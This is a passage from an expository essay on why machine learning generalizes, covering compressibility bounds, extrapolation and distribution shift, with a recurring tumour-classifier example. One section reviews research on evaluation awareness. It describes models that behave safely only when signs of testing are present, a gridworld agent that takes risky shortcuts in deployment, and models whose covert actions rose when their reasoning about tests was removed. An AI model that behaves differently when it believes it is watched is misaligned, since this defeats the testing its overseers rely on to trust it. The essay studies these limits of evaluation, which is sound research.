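With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.19 if K is 5,000 bits, so a rule with a training error of 5% has a true error of at most about 24%. If K is 50,000 bits, the square root is about 0.59, which is useless for a yes/no problem, since guessing gives an error of 50%. We should expect this, because 50,000 bits are enough to store all 50,000 labels in a lookup table. To reduce the gap for the 5,000-bit rule to 0.05, we would need about 690,000 examples.

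The bound can give a network a guarantee no matter how many rules the network could represent, as long as the rule it learns is simple. We also don't need to know the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. We can use any description of the rule in the language we fixed beforehand, although a longer description gives a weaker bound.

All of this concerns new cases from the same distribution. Goldblum and colleagues say so, and they distinguish problems that a learner cannot solve from a trained model's failure on out-of-distribution cases. In the tumour example, the bound on the gap for a 5,000-bit classifier with 302,436 independent training patches would be about 0.08 at the training hospitals, but it would not apply at a new hospital.

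Lattimore and Hutter give a small example in which a bias towards simplicity causes the failure. The inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. Suppose a learner sees the labels of the first eight strings and then chooses the simplest rule that fits. All eight labels are 0, so the simplest rule is probably "always 0", which is wrong for every one of the other eight strings. If a coin toss had decided which strings went into the training set, the learner would very likely have found the right rule. (With so few strings, the choice of programming language affects which rule counts as simplest, but the problem remains with thousands.)

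In both cases the correct rule is simple and the learner is the same, so only the choice of training inputs differs. Lattimore and Hutter prove an error bound for this learner that requires the training inputs to be chosen at random. When the training set is a small fraction of all inputs, the share of unseen inputs the learner gets wrong is at most about twice the complexity of the correct labelling divided by the number of training examples, ignoring some constants. With a complexity of 500 bits and 10,000 random training examples, that is about 10%. No similar bound holds when the training examples come from one side of the problem and the test cases from the other.

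The compressibility argument is also much weaker against the theorems about distribution shift, because their hard cases are often simple. One sentence can describe a response curve that rises in a straight line up to 10 mg and then drops steeply, a domain that consists of one input repeated many times, or a hospital where 99% of the patches are copies of a patch that the classifier gets wrong. These cases may well be rare in practice, but not because they are complex, so dismissing them requires some other reason, such as knowledge of how a drug acts or how hospitals collect their slides.

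### Whether past success can justify the bias

Even if all this is right, we still need a reason to expect the next problem to be simple. The natural reason is that earlier problems were simple, but Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) reply in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the counting argument for inputs applies just as well to whole problems.

Suppose a company has met 99 problems, each with ten inputs and yes/no labels, and a simple rule labelled every input correctly. The 100th problem could have any of 1,024 labellings, all consistent with what the company has seen. If we weight these labellings equally, the 99 successes are no evidence about the 100th problem. Learning from experience which learner to trust is itself a learning problem, so it too needs an inductive bias.

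Evolution doesn't solve this problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures that each compute some function from 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After three days, all the survivors give the right answer for the three inputs they have seen. But if the original population contained every possible function equally often, only one survivor in 19 gives the right answer to a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection can improve performance on new inputs only if some functions were more common than others in the original population.

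Ninety-nine successes are still strong evidence about the 100th problem if we assume that it comes from the same source as the other 99, and most people would be right to act on that evidence. The counting result shows only that the record of successes can't also prove this assumption. In many ordinary cases nobody has a reason to doubt it, but someone who is about to use a model in a new setting usually does, because they are worried that the problems will come from a different source.

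### A bias towards what we could have known

Ebtekar and colleagues also object that the word "simple" has no fixed meaning. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and almost any rule has a short description in some language. If a language had a one-letter command for the stain-colour rule, that rule would count as simpler than the cell-shape rule. Switching between any two languages changes a rule's complexity by at most a constant, but for a particular dataset this constant may be large enough to change which rule counts as simpler.

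They propose to measure program length relative to the information that a predictor's builder already has. For example, someone with no copy of *Hamlet* needs a long description to reproduce the text, while someone with an internet connection needs only a short command. For an AI developer, this information might include software libraries, public datasets and existing models. A predictor counts as accessible if a short program can produce it using this information.

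Their ideal learner is a version of *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence one bit at a time by combining the predictions of all possible programs, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. In their version, every program can also read the available information.

The main result concerns *regret*, the amount by which one predictor's total loss exceeds another's. The loss on each bit is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to that bit. In base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3.

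Suppose another predictor has a 200-bit program. The combined predictor includes this program with a weight of 2^(−200), so it gives any sequence at least 2^(−200) times the probability that the other predictor gives it. Its total log loss is therefore at most 200 bits more than the other predictor's, plus a constant that depends only on the reference computer. This bound holds even for a sequence of a billion bits, and it requires no assumption about where the sequence comes from.

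Ebtekar and colleagues strengthen this result by replacing the length of the rival's program with the information it contains about the data beyond what was already available. A long program full of irrelevant random numbers therefore has no advantage. A program that contains the answers to the test could do much better than the ideal learner, but nobody could write it without already having them. They also prove that no short program can be expected to generate such information, even using random numbers.

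This argument avoids the counting result without claiming that the world is simple. The ideal learner may predict badly, but if it does, no method available to someone with the same information would have done much better. This is less comforting than it sounds for a hospital that wants to know how many tumours the classifier will miss. A bound on regret is compatible with any number of missed tumours, as long as the other methods would have missed about as many.

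The result is also limited because no computer can run the ideal learner, which would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output. For any predictor that a computer can run, another computable predictor does far better on some sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues give some reasons to think that modern networks approximate the ideal, including a proof by other researchers that wide networks are disproportionately likely to compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. But a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program, and Ebtekar and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

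The bound also applies only to the logarithmic loss, under which a predictor can hedge by giving moderate probabilities. If we count mistakes instead, there is a sequence on which the ideal learner gets every bit wrong, while one of the constant predictions, "always 0" or "always 1", is right at least half the time. Such a sequence is extremely hard to construct, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that one would arise naturally. But the theorem doesn't cover the many real decisions that have to be yes or no.

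For distribution shift, the most important limit is that the bound concerns total loss over a sequence. Suppose a very long run of 0s ends when conditions change and a 1 appears. The longer the run, the closer the ideal learner's probability for a 1 gets to zero, so its loss at the change can be large. Its regret stays small because the accessible rivals failed to predict the change too. Training followed by deployment in a new setting can closely resemble this. Ebtekar and colleagues raise the same problem for AI safety, since training on safe responses is equally consistent with behaviour that is always safe and behaviour that is safe only while some condition of training holds.

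They do suggest asking whether the ideal learner, given the same training data, would also make such mistakes. For example, image classifiers sometimes tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If the ideal learner would do the same, a better algorithm won't help, and developers need to supply more information, such as pictures of water birds on land. If it wouldn't, a better algorithm might be enough. Nobody can run the ideal learner to find out, so for now researchers have to rely on argument and on experiments with more data or different methods.

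### Justification relative to a model

Goldblum and colleagues, like Ebtekar and colleagues, look for one bias that suits learning in general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, think this search starts from a mistake. The theorems treat a learning algorithm as taking in data and returning a rule. But many standard algorithms also need a *model*, a set of candidate rules that the user chooses. For example, empirical risk minimization can't start until the user specifies which rules to compare. The inductive bias is then in the user's choice of model, and we can ask separately whether the algorithm uses that model well.

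On this view, sensible and absurd algorithms are no longer tied. Suppose a user supplies 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 independent training examples. The expected error of empirical risk minimization is within about two percentage points of the best rule's error. By the same mathematics, an algorithm that picks the rule with the most training errors has an expected error within about two points of the worst rule's. A user who chose the candidates because some seemed promising would therefore not consider the two algorithms equally justified.

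The same reasoning applies to cross-validation. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a developer could compare 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples, and the validation error of the chosen model would still be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error, with 99% confidence. Cross-validation loses its advantage under Wolpert's uniform average, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert should have to justify his uniform weights, and that his critics need not justify different ones. (They also point out that Wolpert explicitly denied that all algorithms are equivalent in practice.)

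They argue that no general claim about the world is necessary here, because different inferences can rest on different assumptions. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused David Hume of confusing two statements. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that some single assumption, such as "nature is uniform", is needed by every inference. Weak and strong impossibility theorems differ in the same way, in the order of "every" and "some". A pathologist who trains a classifier can rely on what is known about tumours without having a view on whether the universe favours short programs.

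This seems closer to how people argue about models, and it gives them something definite to check. But it isn't a complete justification. Someone still has to defend the choice of candidate rules, and that defence will rely on earlier inferences with their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and think the difficulty is the old philosophical problem of induction rather than a special weakness of machine learning.

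Two further limits matter more when judging a claim about a new setting. First, the guarantees for empirical risk minimization assume that all examples are independent draws from one distribution, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this assumption can't be relaxed very far. The justification is therefore relative to the source of the data as well as to the set of rules. Second, they note that the boundary between algorithm and model is much less clear for deep networks. The developers of a pretrained model never write down the set of rules they expect to contain a good one. The model's bias comes from the network's design, the training procedure and an enormous body of data together, so there may be no short list of assumptions to inspect.

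### Explanations that name no assumption

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, sees a more modest use for the theorems in rejecting explanations of learning that state no assumptions. If an explanation would apply equally well in a world with random labels, it can't fully explain why a learner succeeds in ours.

The common explanation that neural networks learn well because they can approximate any function fails this test. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that histograms can do so too. A network's ability to fit any labels also gives no reason to expect good predictions on unlabeled inputs, since the network can represent every wrong rule as well as the right one.

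Similarly, a small VC dimension guarantees that training error will be close to true error, but this helps only if the class includes a rule that fits the problem, which a small VC dimension doesn't show. If we take any class of yes/no rules and reverse every rule's answer on the same arbitrary set of inputs, the new class has exactly the same VC dimension and therefore the same guarantee. But if the old class contained a good rule for finding tumours, the new one may contain only bad ones.

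Goldblum and colleagues' explanation passes this check. It explicitly assumes that real labels have short descriptions and that networks favour rules with short descriptions, and either assumption could have turned out false. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of inductive bias. They are right that the theorems give no reason to expect a general-purpose learner to fail on real data, but the theorems do show why the explanation needed both assumptions and why evidence that networks are flexible would not have been enough.

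The test is just as useful for claims about new settings. Suppose a company says that its tumour classifier will work at another hospital because networks favour simple rules and tumour diagnosis follows simple rules. That would explain why the classifier succeeds on new slides from the training hospitals. But the company must also assume that the simple rule its network found still holds at the new hospital. Whether the training slides can support that assumption depends on which other rules fit them equally well.

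## Third check: whether the evidence settles behaviour outside the tested range

Even when the world follows smooth, simple rules, a learner may not have enough information to extrapolate. Suppose someone measures a quantity for values of x between 1 and 2 and sees it rise from 1 to 4. The rule x² fits these measurements, and 4^(x−1) fits them roughly, since it equals x² at both ends of the range and never differs from it by more than 0.27 in between. But at x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144. Both rules have very short descriptions, so the argument that real problems are compressible gives little reason to prefer either.

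Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they agree on everything observed, though they may differ elsewhere. Because real measurements contain noise, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, call two hypotheses equivalent to within ε if their root-mean-square difference on the training distribution is at most ε.

Their main example compares the sine wave with a polynomial that approximates it, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880. The root-mean-square difference between the two is 0.0016 from −π to π, but about 230 from π to 3π. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

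### How often any test can pick the right rule

Suppose we know that one of two rules produced our data, but not which one. We have n independent observations from the training range, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. A test is any procedure that looks at the data and names one of the rules. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues says that when the rule less favourable to the test is true, the test is right with probability at most

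Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The proposition has to consider the less favourable rule because a test that always answers "sine" is right every time if the sine is true.

To see where the formula comes from, take the inputs as fixed. Each rule then predicts a list of n values, and noise scatters the observed values around the true list. The best test picks the rule whose list is closer to the observations. It errs only if the noise carries the observations more than halfway towards the wrong list. If the lists are a distance S apart, the test is right with probability Φ(S/2σ). S² is the sum of n squared differences, so it averages at most nε², which gives the bound. (Φ(S/2σ) is a concave function of S², so random variation in the inputs can't raise the bound.)

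With ε = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 52% for 100 observations, hardly better than a coin toss. It rises to 69% for 10,000 observations and 94% for 100,000. For 1,000,000 it is above 99.9999%, which is effectively no limit. The bound applies to cross-validation and any other check that uses only data from the training range.

If the two rules agree exactly on the training distribution, ε is 0 and the bound stays at 50% no matter how much data we collect. This happens with the drug-response curve that bends only above the highest tested dose. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, proves the corresponding result for estimates.

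Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem holds however much data we have, but it no longer applies if we make an assumption such as smoothness. Proposition 1 still holds under that assumption because both of its rules are smooth. An assumption that excluded one of the rules would settle the behaviour outside the tested range, but we can't work out from the training data which one to exclude.

Observations from just outside the training range can help much more. Suppose the root-mean-square gap between the rules is 0.05 in a narrow strip beyond the boundary. With the same noise as before, the best test on 100 observations from the strip picks the right rule with probability Φ(2.5), or 99.4%, compared with at most 69% for 10,000 observations inside the range. Aguilar and colleagues tested this kind of validation by choosing among four sets of input features for data from a sine wave. They picked the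 right set in 244 of 300 trials with cross-validation, and in all 300 with validation on a strip outside the training range. A developer with slides from several hospitals could do something similar by holding out the most unusual hospital. This doesn't help if the rules agree throughout the strip and diverge only farther out.

### How input features affect extrapolation

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on noiseless values of sin x between −π and π. They divided the average absolute error by the average absolute true value, so a model that always predicted 0 would score 100%. The network's error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% between π and 3π. They then trained the same kind of network with sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, and the error was 0.3% in both ranges.

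The periodic features work because x and x + 2π have the same sine and cosine. Every input between π and 3π has the same feature values as one in the training range, so the network no longer has to extrapolate.

The network failed because of how it continues a curve by default. Proposition 1 doesn't explain the failure, as Aguilar and colleagues say, because without noise the data can distinguish the sine from the polynomial. The success is no surprise either, since one of the two added features is the correct answer. The useful finding is that both networks had the same training error, so it didn't show which one would fail.

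A network built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, computes a function made of straight pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that when such networks learned x² between −3 and 3, more training points cut the error inside that range by almost a factor of ten by placing the joins between pieces better. Beyond the last join, the function still continues in a straight line. If that line has the slope of x² at 3, it reaches 51 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100.

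The same training data don't always lead to the same behaviour outside the training range either. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) found that networks that agreed inside the training region tended to extrapolate differently, whatever the size of the region. It also notes that a model can be the only best fit and still extrapolate badly, as the best straight line through data from x² does.

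Pretrained models also depend on assumptions of this kind. Aguilar and colleagues gave the sine data to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, without changing its weights. Its error outside the range was 226.2% when the table contained x, and 0.1% when it contained sin x and cos x. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, had an error of 8.9% without being given sin x or cos x. But when the data came from the polynomial, TimesFM still forecast something close to a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. Continuing the wave is probably a sensible guess for most real series that look like this, but the guess comes from pretraining, not from the data the model was given.

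The experiment with x² and 4^(x−1) shows the effect of features most clearly. x² becomes a straight line when we take logarithms of both x and the measured quantity, while 4^(x−1) becomes one when we take the logarithm of the measured quantity alone. Aguilar and colleagues took noisy data from 4^(x−1) and fitted straight lines using both logarithms, the form suited to x². Between 2 and 10, their predictions were within 5.6% of x² but differed from 4^(x−1), which had produced the data, by 99.8%. Within the range of the data, the error was about 3% with the wrong features and 1% with the right ones. Comparing the two would have hinted at the problem, but someone who tried only one set of features would have had no reason to find 3% suspicious.

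### Tests on scientific data and hospital slides

Aguilar and colleagues ran four tests in the natural sciences, comparing standard inputs with features based on knowledge of the subject. Two of the results below are prediction errors. The other two are AUROC scores, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Training data | Test data | Standard inputs | Knowledge-based features |
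|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of a simulated chemical reaction | Concentrations from 0.4 to 1.2 | Other concentrations from 0 to 2 | 24.4% error | 0.0% error |
| Orbital periods of planets | 1,881 planets closer to their star than half the Earth–Sun distance | 481 planets farther out | 79.0% error | 2.1% error |
| Recognizing DNA that codes for proteins | Baker's yeast | Five other species | AUROC 0.445 to 0.824 | AUROC 0.750 to 0.960 |
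| Recognizing tumours in patches | Three hospitals | Another hospital | AUROC 0.754 | AUROC 0.984 |

The features only partly explain the best results in the chemistry and planet tests, which also used a simpler kind of model. With the right features, a neural network still had an error of 16.9% on the reaction and 60.9% on the planets. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of period, distance and stellar mass. A linear model continues that relationship beyond the data, while the network bends away from it.

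The tumour test used the same dataset as the running example. An image network scored 0.998 on the training hospitals but 0.754 on a hospital it had not seen. Aguilar and colleagues then used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to redraw every patch as if it had the stain of one particular training patch. This raised the score at the new hospital to 0.984 without using any statistics from that hospital. A random colour transformation of the same form lowered the score to 0.631, so the improvement did not come from merely changing the colours.

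Standardizing the colour channels of each patch also worked, giving 0.987 without using the physics of dyes. Both successful methods remove most of the overall colour difference between hospitals, which supports the assumption that these hospitals differ mainly in staining. This is a fairly easy test, because it involves only one new hospital and staining was already the most likely explanation.

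Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features are necessary for out-of-distribution generalization but not sufficient. They tested this with functions that repeat in each of d variables, for which they knew the correct features. The model also had to be able to represent how the variables interact, and it needed roughly 4^d training examples, which is 256 for four variables and about 65,000 for eight.

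Features that were almost right could also fit well inside the training range and poorly outside it. When the assumed frequency of repetition was 10% too low, the error outside the range was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the exact features and 0.554 for none. Inside the range, the wrong features had a lower error than the exact ones, 0.004 against 0.008. In another test with four interacting variables, supplying correct features for only some of them gave errors of 0.503 to 0.599 outside the range, worse than the 0.353 with no special features.

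No particular feature is necessary. TimesFM continued the sine wave fairly well without periodic features, and two different colour corrections worked on the slides. But the right structure has to come from some part of the system, whether the features, the type of model or its pretraining.

### What data can confirm about a feature map

A *feature map* is a rule that turns each input into a representation. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, ask when training data are enough to choose a good one. They assume that the learner has a set of candidate maps, at least one of which has the following three properties.

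| Property | Meaning in the tumour case | Data needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Source preservation | At the training hospitals, the representation allows tumours to be told from healthy tissue as well as the full images do, with a clear gap between the two | Labelled patches from the training hospitals |
| Contraction | Every patch from the new hospital has a representation close to that of some training patch | Those patches, plus unlabelled ones from the new hospital |
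| Bayes unification | Patches from the old and new hospitals with similar representations have the same best label | Labelled patches from both |

Suppose again that cell shape and stain colour work equally well at the training hospitals, so we can't choose between them using the labelled training patches. If the new hospital's dye produces colours that no training hospital had, we can reject colour using only unlabelled patches, because it fails contraction. But the new hospital might reverse the familiar colours, so that its healthy tissue has the colour tumours had at the training hospitals. Colour would then pass the first two checks, and we would need labels from the new hospital to show that it is wrong.

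Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that enough training data will give nearly the lowest possible error on the target if every map that passes the source check also has the other two properties. If even one such map lacks them, a learner that succeeds on the present problem must fail on another problem that has an almost identical training distribution and still satisfies the basic assumption. For arbitrarily large training sets, the learner's error on that second problem exceeds the best possible by more than 25 percentage points, with probability at least 1/4. A similar result holds for learners that also have unlabelled target data.

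A fairly small labelled sample from the new hospital can be enough to choose the map, because the number of labels needed depends on how complicated the set of candidate maps is. This works only if the set contains a good map. Nobody lists the candidates for a large network, so in that case the theorem is more useful as a guide to which data could expose a bad representation than as a guarantee.

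### The same problem in tests of AI systems

Safety tests also cover a limited range of situations. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what such tests can establish about a model's disposition, meaning how it would act in every possible situation. For an office agent, a situation includes all the messages and tool results so far.

He defines evaluation awareness as dependence on a signal Z, meaning anything the model observes that is statistically related to whether it is being tested. Z might be an odd file name or an email account with no old messages. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it covers a model that relies on some feature of the test format and fails without it, as well as one that pursues a different goal when nobody is checking.

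A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that recognizing a test, behaving differently because of it and internally representing the difference can vary partly independently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer counts a model's explicit remarks about being tested, and warns that their absence is not evidence that the model is unaware.

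Santos-Grueiro makes three assumptions:

1. Testers observe the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The possible dispositions include some that depend on Z.
3. Two different dispositions lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation and to different behaviour in some untested one.

Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the observed behaviour can tell the two dispositions apart. In every tested situation, each action has the same probability under both dispositions, so each possible set of test results does too.

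The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which already supplies two dispositions that the tests can't distinguish. They can exist without evaluation awareness, but evaluation awareness matters because it can stop additional tests from helping. Testers can usually add new situations, but if every new test contains the same sign that it is a test, they may keep seeing the behaviour that goes with that sign.

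Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but they are present only half the time in use. One version avoids lava everywhere, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Across 100,000 simulated runs in the test setting, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Testing some layouts without guardrails would have exposed the difference quickly, but the testers would have needed to suspect that guardrails mattered.

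He also proves a bound that gives a reason to make tests realistic. Let R record whether the model is in a test or in use, with each equally likely. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much the model's observations reveal about R. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and use by at most

√(2 · I(Z; R))

If I(Z; R) is 0.005 nats, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, and if it is 0.00005 nats, at most one point. These limits hold even for a model that uses every sign available to it. A one-point difference would be acceptable for many purposes, but it is ten million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

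Running more tests helps if the condition that changes a model's behaviour sometimes occurs in them, but not if it never does. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* shows that the unavoidable error in estimating risk depends on the chance that every test misses the condition. For example, if the condition occurs in one test in 100,000, 10,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. Testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

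The limits on evaluation depend on the assumptions. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers a model that may have trained on the test cases. Testers who see only its outputs on those cases can evaluate it accurately only when nearly all the probability falls on a small set of inputs. Letting testers choose a few additional questions can make evaluation possible in more situations.

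### From possible dispositions to likely ones

Santos-Grueiro says that his theorem doesn't make behavioural tests useless or benchmarks invalid, and that good behaviour in a test doesn't imply deception. The theorem shows that certain dispositions are compatible with the test results, but not how likely a real model is to have one of them.

Suppose that before testing an agent, we think there is a 90% chance that it is safe everywhere, a 9% chance that it is openly unsafe, and a 1% chance that it is safe only in tests. If it passes tests that any openly unsafe agent would fail, the chance that it is safe everywhere rises to 90/91, or 98.9%, and the chance that it is safe only in tests rises to 1.1%. The tests have made us more confident that the agent is safe, but they haven't changed the 90 to 1 odds between "safe everywhere" and "safe only in tests". Someone who thought these two equally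 likely before the tests would still think so afterward.

Philosophers have long discussed the same gap between what evidence allows and what it supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* observes that scholars in many fields casually invoke the idea that evidence can't settle which theory is true. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan objected that theories can all be logically compatible with the evidence without being equally well supported by it. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to treat every disposition that survives the tests as equally likely.

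So we need other evidence about which dispositions training tends to produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay, describes several motivations that could all lead to high reward in training. A model might seek reward itself, seek some long-term goal for which it needs to be deployed, or have a patchwork of habits that each work in particular contexts. These could lead to very different behaviour later. Because training rewards them all, the essay says that predictions also have to draw on "implicit priors", which are other reasons to expect one motivation over another.

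These reasons support different conclusions. Many different long-term goals would lead a model to behave well in training, so a simple count favours that kind of motivation. But a count is informative only if the cases deserve roughly equal weight. The same reasoning would wrongly predict that large networks usually overfit, since far more of the rules that fit their training data generalize badly than well. Speed favours habits and direct reward-seeking, which need less reasoning than working out how good behaviour serves a distant goal. Pretraining on human text may favour the motivations that developers intended, though flawed rewards would work against them. The essay doesn't turn these considerations into probabilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so confidently at present.

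The most natural objection to worrying about evaluation awareness is that "behave well" seems a simpler rule than "behave well when there are signs of a test". Santos-Grueiro replies that he easily trained a small language model to act differently when an evaluation was announced. But the training examples asked for exactly this, so the result shows only that such behaviour is possible. The objection also has a weakness, because a model that has accidentally learned to depend on a feature of its tests may be following the simpler rule, as a tumour classifier does if stain colour is easier to learn than cell shape.

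Evidence from inside a model, or from changing its reasoning, can better distinguish the possibilities. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which removing a model's explicit reasoning about being tested could increase its covert actions. In those cases, the model's behaviour did depend on signs of testing, rather than merely being consistent with such a dependence. How common this is has to be measured. The same is true of more ordinary shifts, for which researchers have much more evidence. They can take models that did equally well on familiar data and see how many still do well on new data.

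## Fourth check: how pretrained models have done on natural shifts

Researchers designed the sine-wave and lava experiments to produce failures, so those experiments don't measure how often models fail on shifts that nobody designed. Measuring that requires test results from many models on data from new places, later years and different sources. The first large collection of such results showed a surprisingly regular pattern, and it is still some of the best evidence that real shifts are milder than the worst cases the theorems allow.

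### Accuracy on a line

*Accuracy on the Line* covers more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For each pair of training and target distributions, it plots every model's accuracy on one against its accuracy on the other. For many pairs, the points lie almost exactly on a line, so a model's accuracy on the training distribution predicts its accuracy on the target distribution, which is usually lower.

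The line is straight only when accuracies are plotted on a probit scale. The *probit* of an accuracy is the number z for which Φ(z), the normal probability used earlier, equals that accuracy. If a shift lowers every model's probit by 0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on the training distribution drops to 78%, one with 95% drops to 87%, and one with 99% drops only to 97%.

The table gives R², which measures how closely the points follow a line and is 1 for a perfect fit. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.

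| Training data | Target data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs, collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | New photographs, collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
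| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models without pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

Where the fit was close, changing a network's size, the length of its training or the number of training examples moved the network along the line but not off it. This pattern is much more regular than the theory predicts. Classical bounds only limit the gap between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on new data to some distance between the two distributions. When that distance is large, the bounds allow for the possibility that the best model on familiar data could be the worst on new data.

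But a predictable loss can still be large. Someone also has to label target data and test some models on it to locate the line, unless a method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works. A hospital with no labels of its own could use the pattern to choose between two classifiers, but it couldn't work out how many tumours either would miss.

### Why the line holds and when it breaks

*Accuracy on the Line* includes a small mathematical model that produces the pattern. There are two classes, and each input is a list of d numbers scattered around the centre of its class. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the scatter σ by γ, and pushes the two centres a distance β in opposite directions along some line. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives

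probit of target accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of training accuracy + (β/γσ) × c

where c is the cosine of the angle between the push and the direction the classifier uses to separate the classes. If the push is random and d is large, it is almost certainly close to a right angle to any direction fixed beforehand. Then c is close to 0 and all the classifiers lie near one line.

Suppose α is 0.7, β is 0.5, γ and σ are 1, and d is 100,000. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the training distribution gets 87.5% on the target, and with 95% probability the random push changes this by less than about 0.1 percentage points. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose a push that makes c equal −1, which lowers accuracy to 74%.

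The order of moves matters here, as it did in the game between the designer and the opponent. The worst-case theorems allow the shift to depend on the model, whereas the shift caused by a new scanner doesn't depend on which classifier the hospital bought. This seems to be the best reason to expect natural shifts to be milder than worst-case ones.

But a shift can coincide with a model's weakness even when no adversary chose it. If every classifier trained at three hospitals relies partly on stain colour, and stain colour differs at the fourth, then c is not close to 0. This may partly explain why the tumour dataset is an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove this spread, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation between the two accuracies.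 Strong augmentation of the training images reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

Training choices can even make the two accuracies move in opposite directions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) took ten networks trained on the tumour patches and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten networks, extra passes raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The changes were often small, and the pattern became obvious only when they added models trained to rely on different features. They also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, including one where models sorted research abstracts from a later period by subject.

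Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse pattern. It disappeared from Teney and colleagues' data when they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. Because of this pattern, a developer who stops training when accuracy on familiar data peaks may discard a version that would have done better on other data.

### CLIP and the question of coverage

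CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was a stronger reason for optimism. It learned from hundreds of millions of images and captions from the web. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match, so it needs no training on the task. Models trained on ImageNet photographs do badly on sketches and paintings of the same objects. CLIP did far better on these images than the line for those models would predict, and many researchers took this as a sign that broad pretraining had largely solved the problem.

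Such a result has two possible explanations. CLIP might have learned what a dog looks like from photographs and recognized one in a sketch, which would be generalization to a new domain. The other explanation, *coverage*, is that CLIP was trained on many sketches of dogs, in which case the test sketches weren't out-of-distribution.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) divides each input's features into causal ones, which determine the label, and spurious ones, which don't but may correlate with it. It proves that if the training data cover every combination of causal and spurious features, then under some assumptions about how the data arise, the best predictor on the training distribution is also the best on every other domain. A hospital archive might contain every stain colour and every kind of tissue but not meet this condition, because it has no healthy tissue in one of the colours.

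Fang and colleagues provided early evidence for coverage in 2022. They showed that CLIP's robustness came from its training distribution, and that the number of images, the use of captions and the training objective mattered little. A 2023 study then removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. This doesn't show that CLIP generalized beyond its training distribution, because the filter removed only near-copies of the test images. At least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than ten million, were still sketches, paintings and the like.

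### Removing a whole domain

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed an entire domain from the training data. They sorted about 200 million web images into photographs and *renditions*, meaning pictures with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. To do this, they labelled 19,000 of the images by hand, trained classifiers on most of them, and set the classifiers' thresholds so that about 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there. These strict thresholds left most of the collection unassigned and yielded 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

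They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. They cleaned the test sets the same way, because many mixed photographs with renditions.

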